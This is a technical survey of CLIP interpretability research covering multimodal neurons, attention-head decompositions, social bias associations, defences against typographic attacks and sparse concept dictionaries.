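| Personal traits | Parenthood | Children, toys, children's drawings, the word "mom" |
| Typography | "-ing" | Similar strings of letters, even when rotated |

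By their estimate, about 4 percent of the neurons in RN50x4 respond mainly to a region, or up to 8 percent with a looser definition. For 64 neurons, the five words that activated them most were all geographical. Dozens of neurons respond to emotions. Some neurons also respond differently depending on how many copies of a person or thing an image shows, although the linear probes showed that CLIP's features are poor for counting.

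Most people and places do not have a neuron of their own, and which ones do varies between models. Donald Trump was the only person with a neuron in every model. Every model also had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom and seemed to include it in a neuron for Europe. A finding about one neuron therefore may not apply to another version of CLIP.

### What "multimodal" means here

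Every input in these experiments was an image, so when Goh and colleagues write that a neuron responds to text, they mean a picture of a word. The text encoder is not involved. They considered agreement between the two encoders less interesting because CLIP's training directly rewards it.

The Spider-Man neuron thus shows that the image encoder links the appearance of a spider with that of the written word "spider". It does not show that the text encoder has a matching neuron, or that the two encoders represent spiders in the same direction of the joint space. Later descriptions sometimes overlook this distinction. *Better Together* (2025) describes CLIP's multimodal neurons as responding to a concept "across both modalities", but it tests for such neurons in a different network, by correlating each neuron's activations on images with its activations on text. That test cannot be applied directly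 to CLIP's neurons, because the image and text encoders share no neurons.

The image encoder also has a limited ability to connect written words with their meanings. A "positivity" neuron responds to pictures of "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", but Goh and colleagues found no case of the model connecting a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. Arabic or Chinese writing activated only the neurons for the corresponding region. For English words, the connection is strong enough to override what else is in the image. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026), 87 of 90 pictures of a colour word written in ink of a different colour had embeddings closer to the written colour than to the ink colour.

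A comparison with neuroscience inspired the name. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. The participants were eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted to locate their seizures (Caltech, 2005). One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a caricature of her, pictures of her as Catwoman and the letters of her name.

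Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports 314 units that each responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, only 86 of which also responded to the written name. Many concept cells became more active when patients recalled the subject without seeing a picture. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites one that responded to Oprah Winfrey's spoken name as well as her written name and photographs. CLIP's image encoder cannot process sound or remember past events, so its neurons resemble concept cells only in responding to pictures and written words.

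### Building emotions from several neurons

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons. To find out how CLIP matches the remaining words with images, Goh and colleagues brought in the text encoder. They simplified the final attention layer by ignoring differences between locations in the image. The similarity between an image and a text is then

$$s = \frac{x^{\top}Wy}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert},$$

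where $x$ holds the activations of the last layer's neurons, $y$ is the text embedding and $W$ is a fixed matrix. For a given text, $Wy$ contains one weight per neuron, which measures how much that neuron raises or lowers the similarity.

Suppose there were only three neurons, for success, grumpiness and relaxation, and the invented weights were (0.6, 0.5, −0.1) for "jealous" and (−0.1, 0.5, 0.6) for "bored". A picture of someone scowling at a trophy might activate the neurons at (2, 1.5, 0). Before the scores are divided by the vectors' lengths, "jealous" would score 1.95 and "bored" 0.55. The grumpiness neuron adds the same amount to both scores, so the difference comes entirely from the success neuron.

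The real weight vectors have thousands of entries. Goh and colleagues computed them for each emotion word in three sentences, such as "i am feeling jealous". They then trained a sparse classifier to identify the word from the weights, which forced it to rely on a few neurons. Finally, they removed by hand some neurons that respond to particular pairs of letters or words. These are some of the combinations that remained:

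| Emotion | Combination of neurons |
|---|---|
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |
| Interested | question mark + heart |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |

Neurons for objects and time periods can also contribute to emotion words. "Powerful" draws on a lightning neuron, and "embarrassed" on one that responds to the years 2000 to 2012. Goh and colleagues summarised the vectors for all the emotion words with two components, which roughly matched two standard dimensions in psychology, how pleasant an emotion is and how intense it is.

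The researchers checked the simplified formula by feeding the encoder a blank image and raising the activation of the top neuron in each combination. The similarity to the corresponding emotion word rose each time. This is good evidence that the top neurons affect the match with text, but the test did not cover the other neurons in each combination. The classifier also selects neurons that distinguish one emotion word from another, so it can leave out neurons that matter equally to many of the words. "Success + grumpy" is therefore a partial description of how CLIP matches images with "jealous", and it depends on names that people chose for the neurons.

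### Where single neurons fall short

Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76 percent interpretable. Another 18 percent were polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, and the researchers could not make sense of the remaining 6 percent. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be from 64 to 88 percent.

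Some polysemantic neurons respond to several things that are alike only in how their names are written. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. It may have formed early in training, when the network could not yet distinguish the words, and later come to respond to images related to each. Goh and colleagues do not rule out that the grouping is a coincidence.

A concept can also lack a neuron of its own. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but found no neuron for the city and no simple combination of neurons, such as "California" plus "city". The information is probably spread over many neurons. This is one reason to look for other units, such as those of sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds that each of these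 units responds to a more consistent set of images than CLIP's own neurons do.

Even a neuron with a clear meaning may have little effect on the output. The images that activate it show what it detects, but its effect depends on how later layers use its activation.

### Following a neuron through later layers

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) measured this influence in vision transformers, mainly the 12-layer ViT-B/32. A neuron here is one hidden value in a layer's MLP, and its direct contribution to the final class token is negligible. Replacing its activation with an average and measuring the change in output can understate its influence, because many neurons carry similar information and the others partly compensate.

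Gandelsman and colleagues therefore follow the path from a neuron through the later attention heads. At token $i$, neuron $n$ in layer $l$ adds its activation $p_i^{l,n}$ times a fixed vector $w^{l,n}$. Head $h$ in a later layer $l'$ gives token $i$ the weight $a_i^{l',h}$, applies a fixed matrix $W_{VO}^{l',h}$ and adds the result to the class token, which $P$ projects into the joint space. Adding up these paths gives the neuron's second-order effect on image $I$:

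$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \big(p_i^{l,n}(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\,\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big).$$

The second bracket is the same for every image. The image determines only how much of each head's fixed direction goes into the sum.

Gandelsman and colleagues found that neurons in layers 8 to 10 had the largest second-order effects. When they replaced all such effects from layer 9 with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6 percent. It fell only to 52.3 percent when they instead averaged the neurons' overall effects, which include compensation by later layers. The 29.6 percent figure is a better measure of what the neurons contribute, while the 52.3 percent figure better reflects what the network would lose without them.

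Gandelsman and colleagues found that each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2 percent of images. The effect pointed mostly in one direction, although it could have differed for every image. Accuracy barely changed when they replaced each effect with a multiple of a single fixed direction plus a constant.

They then approximated each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of a small set of text embeddings, chosen from common English words or from image descriptions. One neuron's top words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images it affected most included both cars and boats. The approximation needed 128 texts per neuron to bring accuracy close to its original level.

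To test the descriptions, the researchers used them to fool CLIP. If a neuron that helps to distinguish deer from dogs also responds to some unrelated object, adding that object to a picture of a dog should make "deer" more likely. The researchers collected such objects from the neurons' descriptions and had an image generator make pictures of dogs with them. On average, CLIP classified 22.7 out of 100 of these pictures as deer, compared with 0.3 when the objects came from randomly chosen neurons. In four other tests, such as getting CLIP to mistake ships for trucks, five to eight images in 100 fooled it, again more than with random neurons. The descriptions therefore capture real influences on classification, though most of the images did not fool the model.

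The formula leaves out the ways a neuron can change where later heads attend and activate or suppress neurons in later layers. In the larger ViT-L/14, removing a single layer's second-order effects did less damage because the effects were spread over more layers.

### Splitting a neuron by attention head

This method does not carry over to CLIP's ResNets, where a nonlinear function follows every addition and prevents a simple sum over layers. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, therefore analyse only the last convolutional layer, the one with the Spider-Man neuron, and the attention layer that follows it. They write the image embedding, before CLIP sets its length to one, as a sum over neurons $n$, heads $h$ and locations $i$:

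$$M(I) = \sum_{n}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} a_i^{h}(I)\,z_{i,n}(I)\,W_{VO}^{n,h}.$$

Here $z_{i,n}$ is the neuron's activation at location $i$, $a_i^h$ is the head's attention to that location, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is a fixed vector for each pair of neuron and head. Bu and Gandelsman tested how many directions it takes to reproduce these contributions in RN50x16, a larger ResNet:

| Approximation | ImageNet accuracy (percent) |
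|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.7 |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7 |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9 |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0 |
| Four directions per neuron | 70.0 |

The perfect score for pairs follows from the formula, because a pair always adds some multiple of the same vector. The loss for whole neurons is informative because it shows that a neuron in this layer affects the embedding in several directions at once, depending on which heads use its output, so a single label cannot fully describe its effect.

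Replacing all but the most important 20 percent of neuron-head pairs with their averages lowered accuracy by only about five points. Some pairs are also more specific than their neurons. One neuron responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through head 21 is largest for clothing with butterflies on it. The top word in the automatic text description of this pair was "butterfly", which leaves out the clothing.

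Bu and Gandelsman also used the pairs to segment images, reaching 26.2 percent mIoU on Pascal Context, compared with 22.8 percent for MaskCLIP on the same ResNet. Many pairs still respond to unrelated things, so splitting neurons reduces polysemanticity but does not remove it.

### Social associations

Some neurons connect groups of people with harmful ideas. OpenAI reported a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The combinations of neurons that represent emotions contain similar links. "Pressured" draws on a neuron for Asian culture, and "confident" draws on one for being overweight.

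Looking only at the strongest activations can hide such links. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for a neuron that responds to East Africa. Flags, country names and other national symbols activated it most strongly, but at medium levels of activation, which are much more common, it responded mainly to people's ethnicity. A neuron for a sensitive subject is not harmful in itself. Goh and colleagues suggest that a hate-speech neuron could help match hateful images with captions that refute them.

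Many of these associations probably come from the training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of about 200 million people in a public collection of image-text pairs. A linear formula based on how often a gender appears alongside particular words predicted 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on that collection. OpenAI has not released the original CLIP's training data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis for that model.

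OpenAI warned that the associations would probably persist in zero-shot use and after further training. They do affect image search results. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) used descriptions of occupations to search a collection of faces. With an unmodified ViT-B/16, the gender skew was 33.5, meaning the overrepresented gender appeared at roughly 1.4 times its share of the collection. Switching off gender-related units of a sparse autoencoder reduced the skew to 21.5 when done in the image encoder and to 16.2 when done in the text encoder. The image encoder's neurons are therefore only one source of the skew.

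The evidence that CLIP's biases carry over is weaker for systems that train further layers on its features. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) took ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, connected each to the same frozen language model, and trained only the projector between them. Across 28 comparisons of bias before and after training, the strongest rank correlation was 0.61, and none was statistically significant. Training made the projected features of the ten models more alike, which may explain why the original differences mattered little.

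With only ten models, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate link. All ten could also have passed on the same associations, which a comparison between them would not detect. Developers who reuse CLIP's features therefore need to measure bias in the finished system, even if they choose an encoder that scores well on its own.

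## What individual attention heads contribute

Neurons in CLIP's vision transformers affect the embedding almost entirely through the attention heads of later layers. In a 2023 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues measured what each head adds to the embedding and described it in words.

### Splitting the embedding into heads and patches

The final class token is a running sum and the projection $P$ is linear, so $P$ can act on each term separately. Before CLIP sets its length to one, the embedding of image $I$ is therefore

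$$M(I) = P\,[Z^0]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l} P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l} P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l)]_{\text{cls}},$$

where "cls" picks out the class token. Each attention update is in turn a sum over heads and tokens. Head $h$ in layer $l$ gives token $i$ the weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ and multiplies the token $z_i^{l-1}$ by a fixed matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$. After projection, the contribution of one token through one head is

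$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}.$$

ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 tokens, which gives 98,688 of these terms. Each is a 768-number vector in the joint space. Its dot product with a text embedding measures how much that token, through that head, raises or lowers the match with the text. Summing the terms of one head gives the head's contribution, and summing the terms of one patch across all layers and heads gives the patch's contribution.

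The equations leave out a normalisation step before the projection. This step rescales the class token by an amount that depends on all the updates together. Gandelsman and colleagues record this amount for each image and then treat it as fixed, so the terms still add up to the embedding.

Replacing a component's contribution with its average over ImageNet's validation images removes whatever distinguishes one image from another, so the resulting loss of accuracy shows how much that contribution matters. This was tested in three OpenCLIP models. Averaging the direct contributions of all MLPs lowered ViT-L/14's zero-shot accuracy only from 75.25 to 74.12 percent. The loss was 1.7 points for the larger ViT-H/14 and 3.2 for the smaller ViT-B/16. Averaging the contributions of all attention layers before the last four also made little difference, but averaging the last four as well caused a large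 drop.

The MLPs and early layers are still important through their influence on later layers, which this test leaves unchanged. Gandelsman and colleagues later traced the effects of neurons through the heads that follow them, and found that averaging these effects for a single MLP layer in ViT-B/32 cut accuracy by more than half. The early layers and MLPs evidently prepare the information in the tokens, and the last four attention layers move most of it into the class token.

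Not all vision transformers show this concentration. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) averaged the layers of six models one by one, starting from the last. The accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 quickly fell to zero. The accuracy of four models trained on ImageNet, including the original DINO, reached zero only after more than half the layers had been averaged. These four models seem to hold the same useful information in many layers, so removing one component reveals less about its role.

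### Describing a head with TextSpan

A head produces a different vector for every image. TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues introduce, looks for a short list of phrases whose directions account for most of this variation. It needs the head's contributions for a collection of images and a pool of candidate descriptions with their text embeddings. It then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the dot product of every description with every head output, and choose the description whose dot products vary most across the images.
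2. Remove the chosen direction from all the head outputs.
3. Remove it from all the remaining descriptions too, so that near-synonyms of the chosen one do not follow it onto the list.

Suppose a head's output had only two numbers and four images gave (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The pool has three descriptions, with invented embeddings:

| Description | Embedding | Variance, round 1 | What remains | Variance, round 2 |
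|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an image with a red colour" | (1, 0) | **4.50** | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "an image with warm colours" | (0.8, 0.6) | 3.06 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |
| "a photo taken at night" | (0, 1) | 0.50 | (0, 1) | **0.50** |

In the first round, "red" has the highest variance, and its direction accounts for 4.5 of the total variance of 5. Removing that direction leaves the outputs (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). "Warm colours" has the second-highest variance in the first round, but most of its embedding points in the same direction as "red", so the second choice is "night". Ranking the descriptions by their first-round variance would have selected two colour descriptions and left out "night", the other property that the head's output varies with.

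Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan to the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14, with a pool of 3,498 descriptions written by ChatGPT. These are some of the top descriptions, with layers and heads numbered from zero:

| Head | Examples from its top five descriptions | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" | Colours |
| Layer 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" | Counting |
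| Layer 21, head 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" | Geographical locations |
| Layer 22, head 2 | "Urban subway station", "Cozy home interior" | Kinds of place |
| Layer 22, head 8 | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" | Letters |
| Layer 21, head 4 | "An image with dogs", "A picture of a bridge", "A photo with the letter R" | Unclear |

A head with a clear role can also be used to find images that are alike in one respect, by comparing images on that head's output instead of their full embeddings. In a published example, a colour head returned images of other black-and-white objects, while a counting head returned images with two objects.

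### How well the labels fit

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the descriptions by keeping only the part of each head's output that lies along its chosen text directions and replacing everything else in the model with its average. With 60 descriptions per head, accuracy was 72.77 percent, close to the original 75.25. This is only limited evidence for the descriptions, because a head in ViT-L/14 works with just 64 numbers internally (1,024 divided among 16 heads). Its output therefore varies in about 64 directions, and almost any 60 different descriptions would cover most of them. The results with only ten descriptions per head are stronger evidence, since ChatGPT's descriptions gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors.

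The labels a head can receive depend on the pool of descriptions. After a first round of results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of kinds they had noticed, such as colours and letters, which made it easier to find heads that fit them. A pool of 28,767 descriptions based on ImageNet's classes gave higher accuracy than the ChatGPT pool when each head had only a few descriptions, but the two were about equal at 60 per head. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) labels heads from the singular vectors of their weights, so it needs no image collection, but it still takes the labels from a list of concepts.

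A short label can also hide differences within a head. The "counting" head's top descriptions include both groups of people and written numbers, so it may respond partly to numerals in the picture, which is different from counting objects. Bu and Gandelsman argue that each head has to encode several concepts because a model learns far more concepts than it has heads. Different heads also overlap in what they represent, and at least four of the 64 have top-five lists made up mostly of colours.

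Balasubramanian and colleagues also found no one-to-one match between components and image features in other vision transformers. In the larger models, Swin and MaxViT, no single component responded strongly to any of the features they examined, but groups of components did. The researchers therefore score each pair of component and feature instead of assigning each component one role. Gandelsman and colleagues list three possible reasons why some of CLIP's heads have no clear label: the head may have no coherent role, the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, or several heads may have a role only in combination.

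### Removing the background from a decision

A practical test of the labels is whether removing heads with a certain label has the expected effect. Waterbirds is a dataset made by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds. Classifiers tend to rely on the background, so they often mistake a landbird over water for a waterbird. Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan descriptions, picked out the heads that seemed to track locations, and averaged their direct contributions. They did not train anything. These are the zero-shot accuracies of ViT-L/14, in percent:

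| Image | Original model | Without location heads |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2 | 77.8 |
| Landbird on water | 47.7 | 72.9 |
| Landbird on land | 94.8 | 94.9 |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 48 to 73 percent, and both groups with a mismatched background improved. This is consistent with the heads carrying information about the background.

The result was less clear for the other model sizes. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 45.6 to 57.5 percent with ViT-B/16 and from 37.2 to 43.3 percent with ViT-H/14. With ViT-H/14, however, accuracy for waterbirds on water fell by 7.5 points. As a control, the researchers removed ten random heads and kept the best result of five attempts. This raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points with ViT-L/14 and by 6.7 points with ViT-B/16, more than half of ViT-B/16's gain from removing location heads.

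Removing heads can thus help even when nobody has identified what they do. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) searches for the heads whose removal improves CLIP's performance on a given task. A rise in accuracy after removing a head is therefore weak evidence that the head's label is correct, unless it is clearly larger than the rise from removing other heads, as it was for ViT-L/14.

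*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) also selects heads by their measured effect, not by reading descriptions of them. Its method, Locate-Then-Correct, looks for heads that push predictions away from the right answer in the worst-performing groups and replaces their outputs with averages. It then doubles the part of the output that lies along the class directions in heads that carry information about the class.

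### Which patches match a description

Adding up the contributions by patch instead of by head gives a map of how much each part of the image contributes to its match with a text. Each patch's score is the dot product of its total contribution with the embedding of a text such as "An image of a dog". Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the average map over all ImageNet classes, then mark every patch above a threshold as part of the object.

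On 4,276 ImageNet images with outlined objects, this method labelled 75.2 percent of pixels correctly and reached an mIoU of 54.5 percent. Of six other methods tested for explaining a model's output, one had the highest pixel accuracy, 70.3 percent, and another had the highest mIoU, 47.5 percent. The task is only to separate one known object from the background, so these scores are not comparable with those for segmentation into dozens of classes.

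The two ways of splitting the embedding can also be combined. For a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the description that best matched one location head's output was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches showing the tower contributed most to it. This supports the label, but Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that the patch tokens in such a sum are the ones entering the head, and in a late layer these already contain information from other patches.

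### Are heads specialised at all?

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, conclude that attention heads are "minimally specialized". They studied a standard ViT-B image classifier, not CLIP. For each image, they used gradients to estimate how much each internal value contributed to the score of the predicted class, then added up the values within each of a layer's 12 heads. They measured how unevenly the contributions $x$ were spread over the heads with the Hoyer index,

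$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1},$$

where $n$ is 12, $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the length of the vector. The index is 0 if all heads contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. The real heads scored slightly higher than random groupings of the same internal values, but the difference was well within the variation between images.

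This index measures whether a few heads dominate the decision about an image, not whether a head tracks the same property from one image to the next. If one head always tracked colour, another shape and a third location, and all contributed equally to every decision, the index would be 0 even though the heads were completely specialised. The finding is still evidence against the idea that a classifier relies on one or two expert heads for each image.

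*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) reports clear specialisation, but in language models. Its method resembles TextSpan but replaces CLIP's text embeddings with the vectors a language model uses to choose its output words. The researchers rank heads by how much of the variation in each head's output a list of related words can explain, then reverse the sign of the top heads' outputs. In Mistral-7B, reversing the top eight heads (0.8 percent of the total) noticeably reduced performance on questions whose answer is a country, and affected other questions less. Reversing random heads had no significant effect.

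They also tested LLaVA-NeXT, which has a CLIP image encoder, but changed only heads in its language model. Reversing 16 heads removed almost all colour words from its captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80 percent of its original value. The results depend on the word lists, which can be incomplete.

The two studies examined different models and measured different things, and therefore do not contradict each other. Neither examined CLIP's image encoder, so evidence for specialised heads in CLIP has to come from experiments on CLIP. The most thorough of these experiments are on heads that carry information about written words.

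### How a written word overrides an object

A typographic attack adds a misleading word to an image to change how a model classifies it, as with the apple labelled "iPod". *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM in which 99 vision-language models lost 26 percent accuracy on average under such attacks. In that benchmark, words added by computer had much the same effect as handwritten ones.

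Reading helps CLIP in training, since the words on a product or a sign often appear in the caption as well. The image embedding is a sum, so a word and an object can both contribute to it. The class with the highest total wins, even if most of the model's components favour another class. Suppose these were the contributions to the similarity between the apple photograph and two class names (invented numbers, leaving out the division by length):

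| | "apple" | "iPod" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that respond to written words | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Everything else | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.29 |

With $t = 100$, CLIP would give "iPod" a probability of 95 percent, but without the first row it would give "apple" 99.9 percent. This would also explain why DALL-E 2's decoder could still draw apples from the embedding.

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traces where in the network information about a written word enters CLIP's class token. The researchers added the name of a wrong class at a random place in images from 100 ImageNet classes. At every layer of OpenCLIP models from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to identify the object and one to identify the written word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually over the layers, while the word probe's accuracy was low in the first half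 of the network and then rose sharply, passing 99 percent at the last layer in every model. Attention layers generally raised the accuracy of both probes and MLPs tended to lower it, so the researchers looked for the source of the word information among the attention heads.

They scored each head by how much of its attention falls on text. For this they took 10,000 photographs and added words at the bottom centre, so that they knew which patches contained text. With $A_j(x)$ for the attention that the class token gives to patch $j$ of image $x$ through a particular head, the head's score is

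$$T = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} A_j(x)}{\sum_{j} A_j(x)}.$$

The top sum covers the patches with text and the bottom sum covers all patches. In ViT-B, most heads showed no preference for the text, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. All of these were in the second half of the network, and the word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after these heads.

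### Switching off the heads that respond to text

Attention to a word does not prove that a head passes on its meaning, so Hufe and colleagues changed how much the heads attend to patches. In the selected heads, they set the weight that the class token gives to itself to values from 0 to 1 and rescaled the rest, so a higher value left less attention for the patches. As this weight increased, the probability of the written word fell and that of the object rose. This graded response to a direct intervention is much better evidence of the heads' role than a list of matching phrases.

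This weight also seems to switch the heads on and off. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B attended more to patches when an image contained added text. It did the same for some unaltered images, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright notices.

Dyslexify, the defence that Hufe and colleagues built on these findings, goes through the heads in order of their scores. It tentatively removes each one by setting its contribution to the class token to zero, leaving the patch tokens unchanged, and then measures accuracy on images with and without misleading words. If removing a head does not improve accuracy on the images with misleading words, the head is kept. The search stops when removing a head would bring the total drop in accuracy on ordinary images to one percentage point or more, or when ten heads in a row have failed to help.

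The procedure removed at most 10.1 percent of a model's heads. On images from 100 ImageNet classes with words added, accuracy rose by between 16.7 and 22.1 points across five model sizes, while accuracy on the original images fell by less than one point. Photographs of objects with real written labels are a better test, because the search had used training images from the same ImageNet classes. Accuracy on three sets of these photographs rose by 9 to 31 points. ViT-L lost more accuracy on some other tasks, falling 1.7 points at identifying aircraft and 1.2 at identifying food.

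Dyslexify also worked on WhyLesionCLIP, a model built on OpenCLIP's ViT-L that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Misleading words added to the images reduced its accuracy at detecting melanoma by up to 22 points, and Dyslexify recovered up to 19.3 points. Accuracy on unaltered images rose in three of four datasets. The defence suits this model because classifying skin lesions requires little reading, but it would remove a useful ability from a model that identifies products by their packaging.

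### Finding the heads without class labels

Dyslexify needs labelled images and tests heads one by one, which becomes slow in large models. Two methods from 2026 choose the heads from unlabelled images instead. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, published in July, also consider what a head takes from the patches it attends to. They draw many random directions in the space of the head's output. For one direction, let $V_j$ be the strength of patch $j$ along it, $A_j$ the attention to that patch, and $F$ the sum of all $A_jV_j$. The effect of slightly raising the raw attention score of patch $j$ is then

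$$A_j\,(V_j - F).$$

Suppose a patch with text has $A = 0.5$ and $V = 0.9$, and two other patches have $V = 0.1$ and share the remaining attention. Then $F$ is 0.5 and the text patch gets $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, while the other two get negative values. The method keeps only the positive values and compares their average over text patches with their average over the rest. Most random directions have no clear meaning, but averaging the score over many directions and images identifies heads whose output depends on text. The method uses 1,280 images and takes less than a minute on one graphics processor.

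The method removes heads that score more than one standard deviation above the average for their layer. On ViT-H/14, this removed 15 heads and raised accuracy on RTA-100, one of the sets with real labels, from 53.4 to 76.3 percent. A looser threshold removed 24 heads and gave almost the same accuracy, while a stricter one removed only four and gave 66.5 percent. The information about words is therefore spread across more than two heads.

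The November method, which the same group describes in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), replaces the random directions with learned ones. The group trains a small network to describe each head's output with a few units from a large set, then collects the images that activate each unit. Images that activate a unit for Siamese cats have similar CLIP embeddings, while images that activate a unit for a string of letters may share only the writing. The Clarity Score is the average cosine similarity between the images that activate a unit, and a low average over a head's units suggests that the head responds to text.

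Units that respond to several unrelated things could also produce a low Clarity Score. But in the last fifth of the layers, heads with low scores tended to score high on the text measure from July, which uses known text locations, so the two measures largely agree.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five OpenCLIP models. The "Unaltered" column covers the 100 ImageNet classes, and the other three cover photographs with misleading labels. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, does not change the image encoder and instead learns an extra token for the text prompts. Where the reports differ for the same method, the table gives a range.

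| Method | Unaltered | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6–51.3 | 54.8–55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.0–81.3 | 66.1–68.5 | 63.7–70.7 | 70.1–72.2 |
| Random directions (July) | 81.0 | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Learned units, text measure (November) | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| Learned units, Clarity Score (November) | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |

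Both new methods generally did better than Dyslexify. The learned units had no consistent advantage over random directions, which did better on all three sets of photographs when both used the same text measure. These differences are small, given that Dyslexify's average on one set varied by seven points between reports.

The November paper also introduces a version that removes a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text. With the Clarity Score, this reduced the average loss on unaltered images from 1.0 to 0.2 points, and the largest loss, in ViT-bigG, from 2.9 to 0.4 points. However, scores on the three sets with misleading labels were 2 to 6 points lower. Choosing the threshold also requires labelled images with misleading words, so this version is not fully label-free.

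These defences protect the class token, but LLaVA and similar systems use the patch tokens, which can still carry the written word. In July, Liu and colleagues therefore set the selected heads' outputs to zero for every token in the image encoders of seven multimodal language models. On multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text, average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points for three Qwen3-VL models, by 1.5 and 1.7 points for two Gemma 3 models, and by at most 0.2 points for two InternVL3.5 models. These gains are far smaller than the gains in zero-shot classification. The remaining heads may still pass the text between patches, and the language model may recognise the letters from the patches themselves.

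## Describing an embedding as a short list of concepts

Many of CLIP's neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and some concepts have no neuron of their own. One can instead treat the whole embedding as a weighted sum of concept directions, with only a few needed for any one image. A photograph of a dog on a beach might be described as 0.6 of "dog" plus 0.4 of "beach", with a weight of zero for thousands of other concepts.

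### Concepts as directions

This approach rests on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network represents many concepts as directions, and that an input's representation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts it contains. Let $x$ be an embedding and let $C$ be a matrix with one concept direction in each column. The matrix is the dictionary, and its columns are the atoms. The sparse coding problem is to reproduce $x$ closely with as few atoms as possible:

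$$\min_{w}\ \lVert w\rVert_0 \quad\text{such that}\quad \cos(x,\,Cw)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon,$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_0$ is the number of weights that are not zero and $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to accept. A dictionary usually has far more atoms than the embedding has numbers, so many sets of weights fit equally well. Asking for the shortest list narrows the choice.

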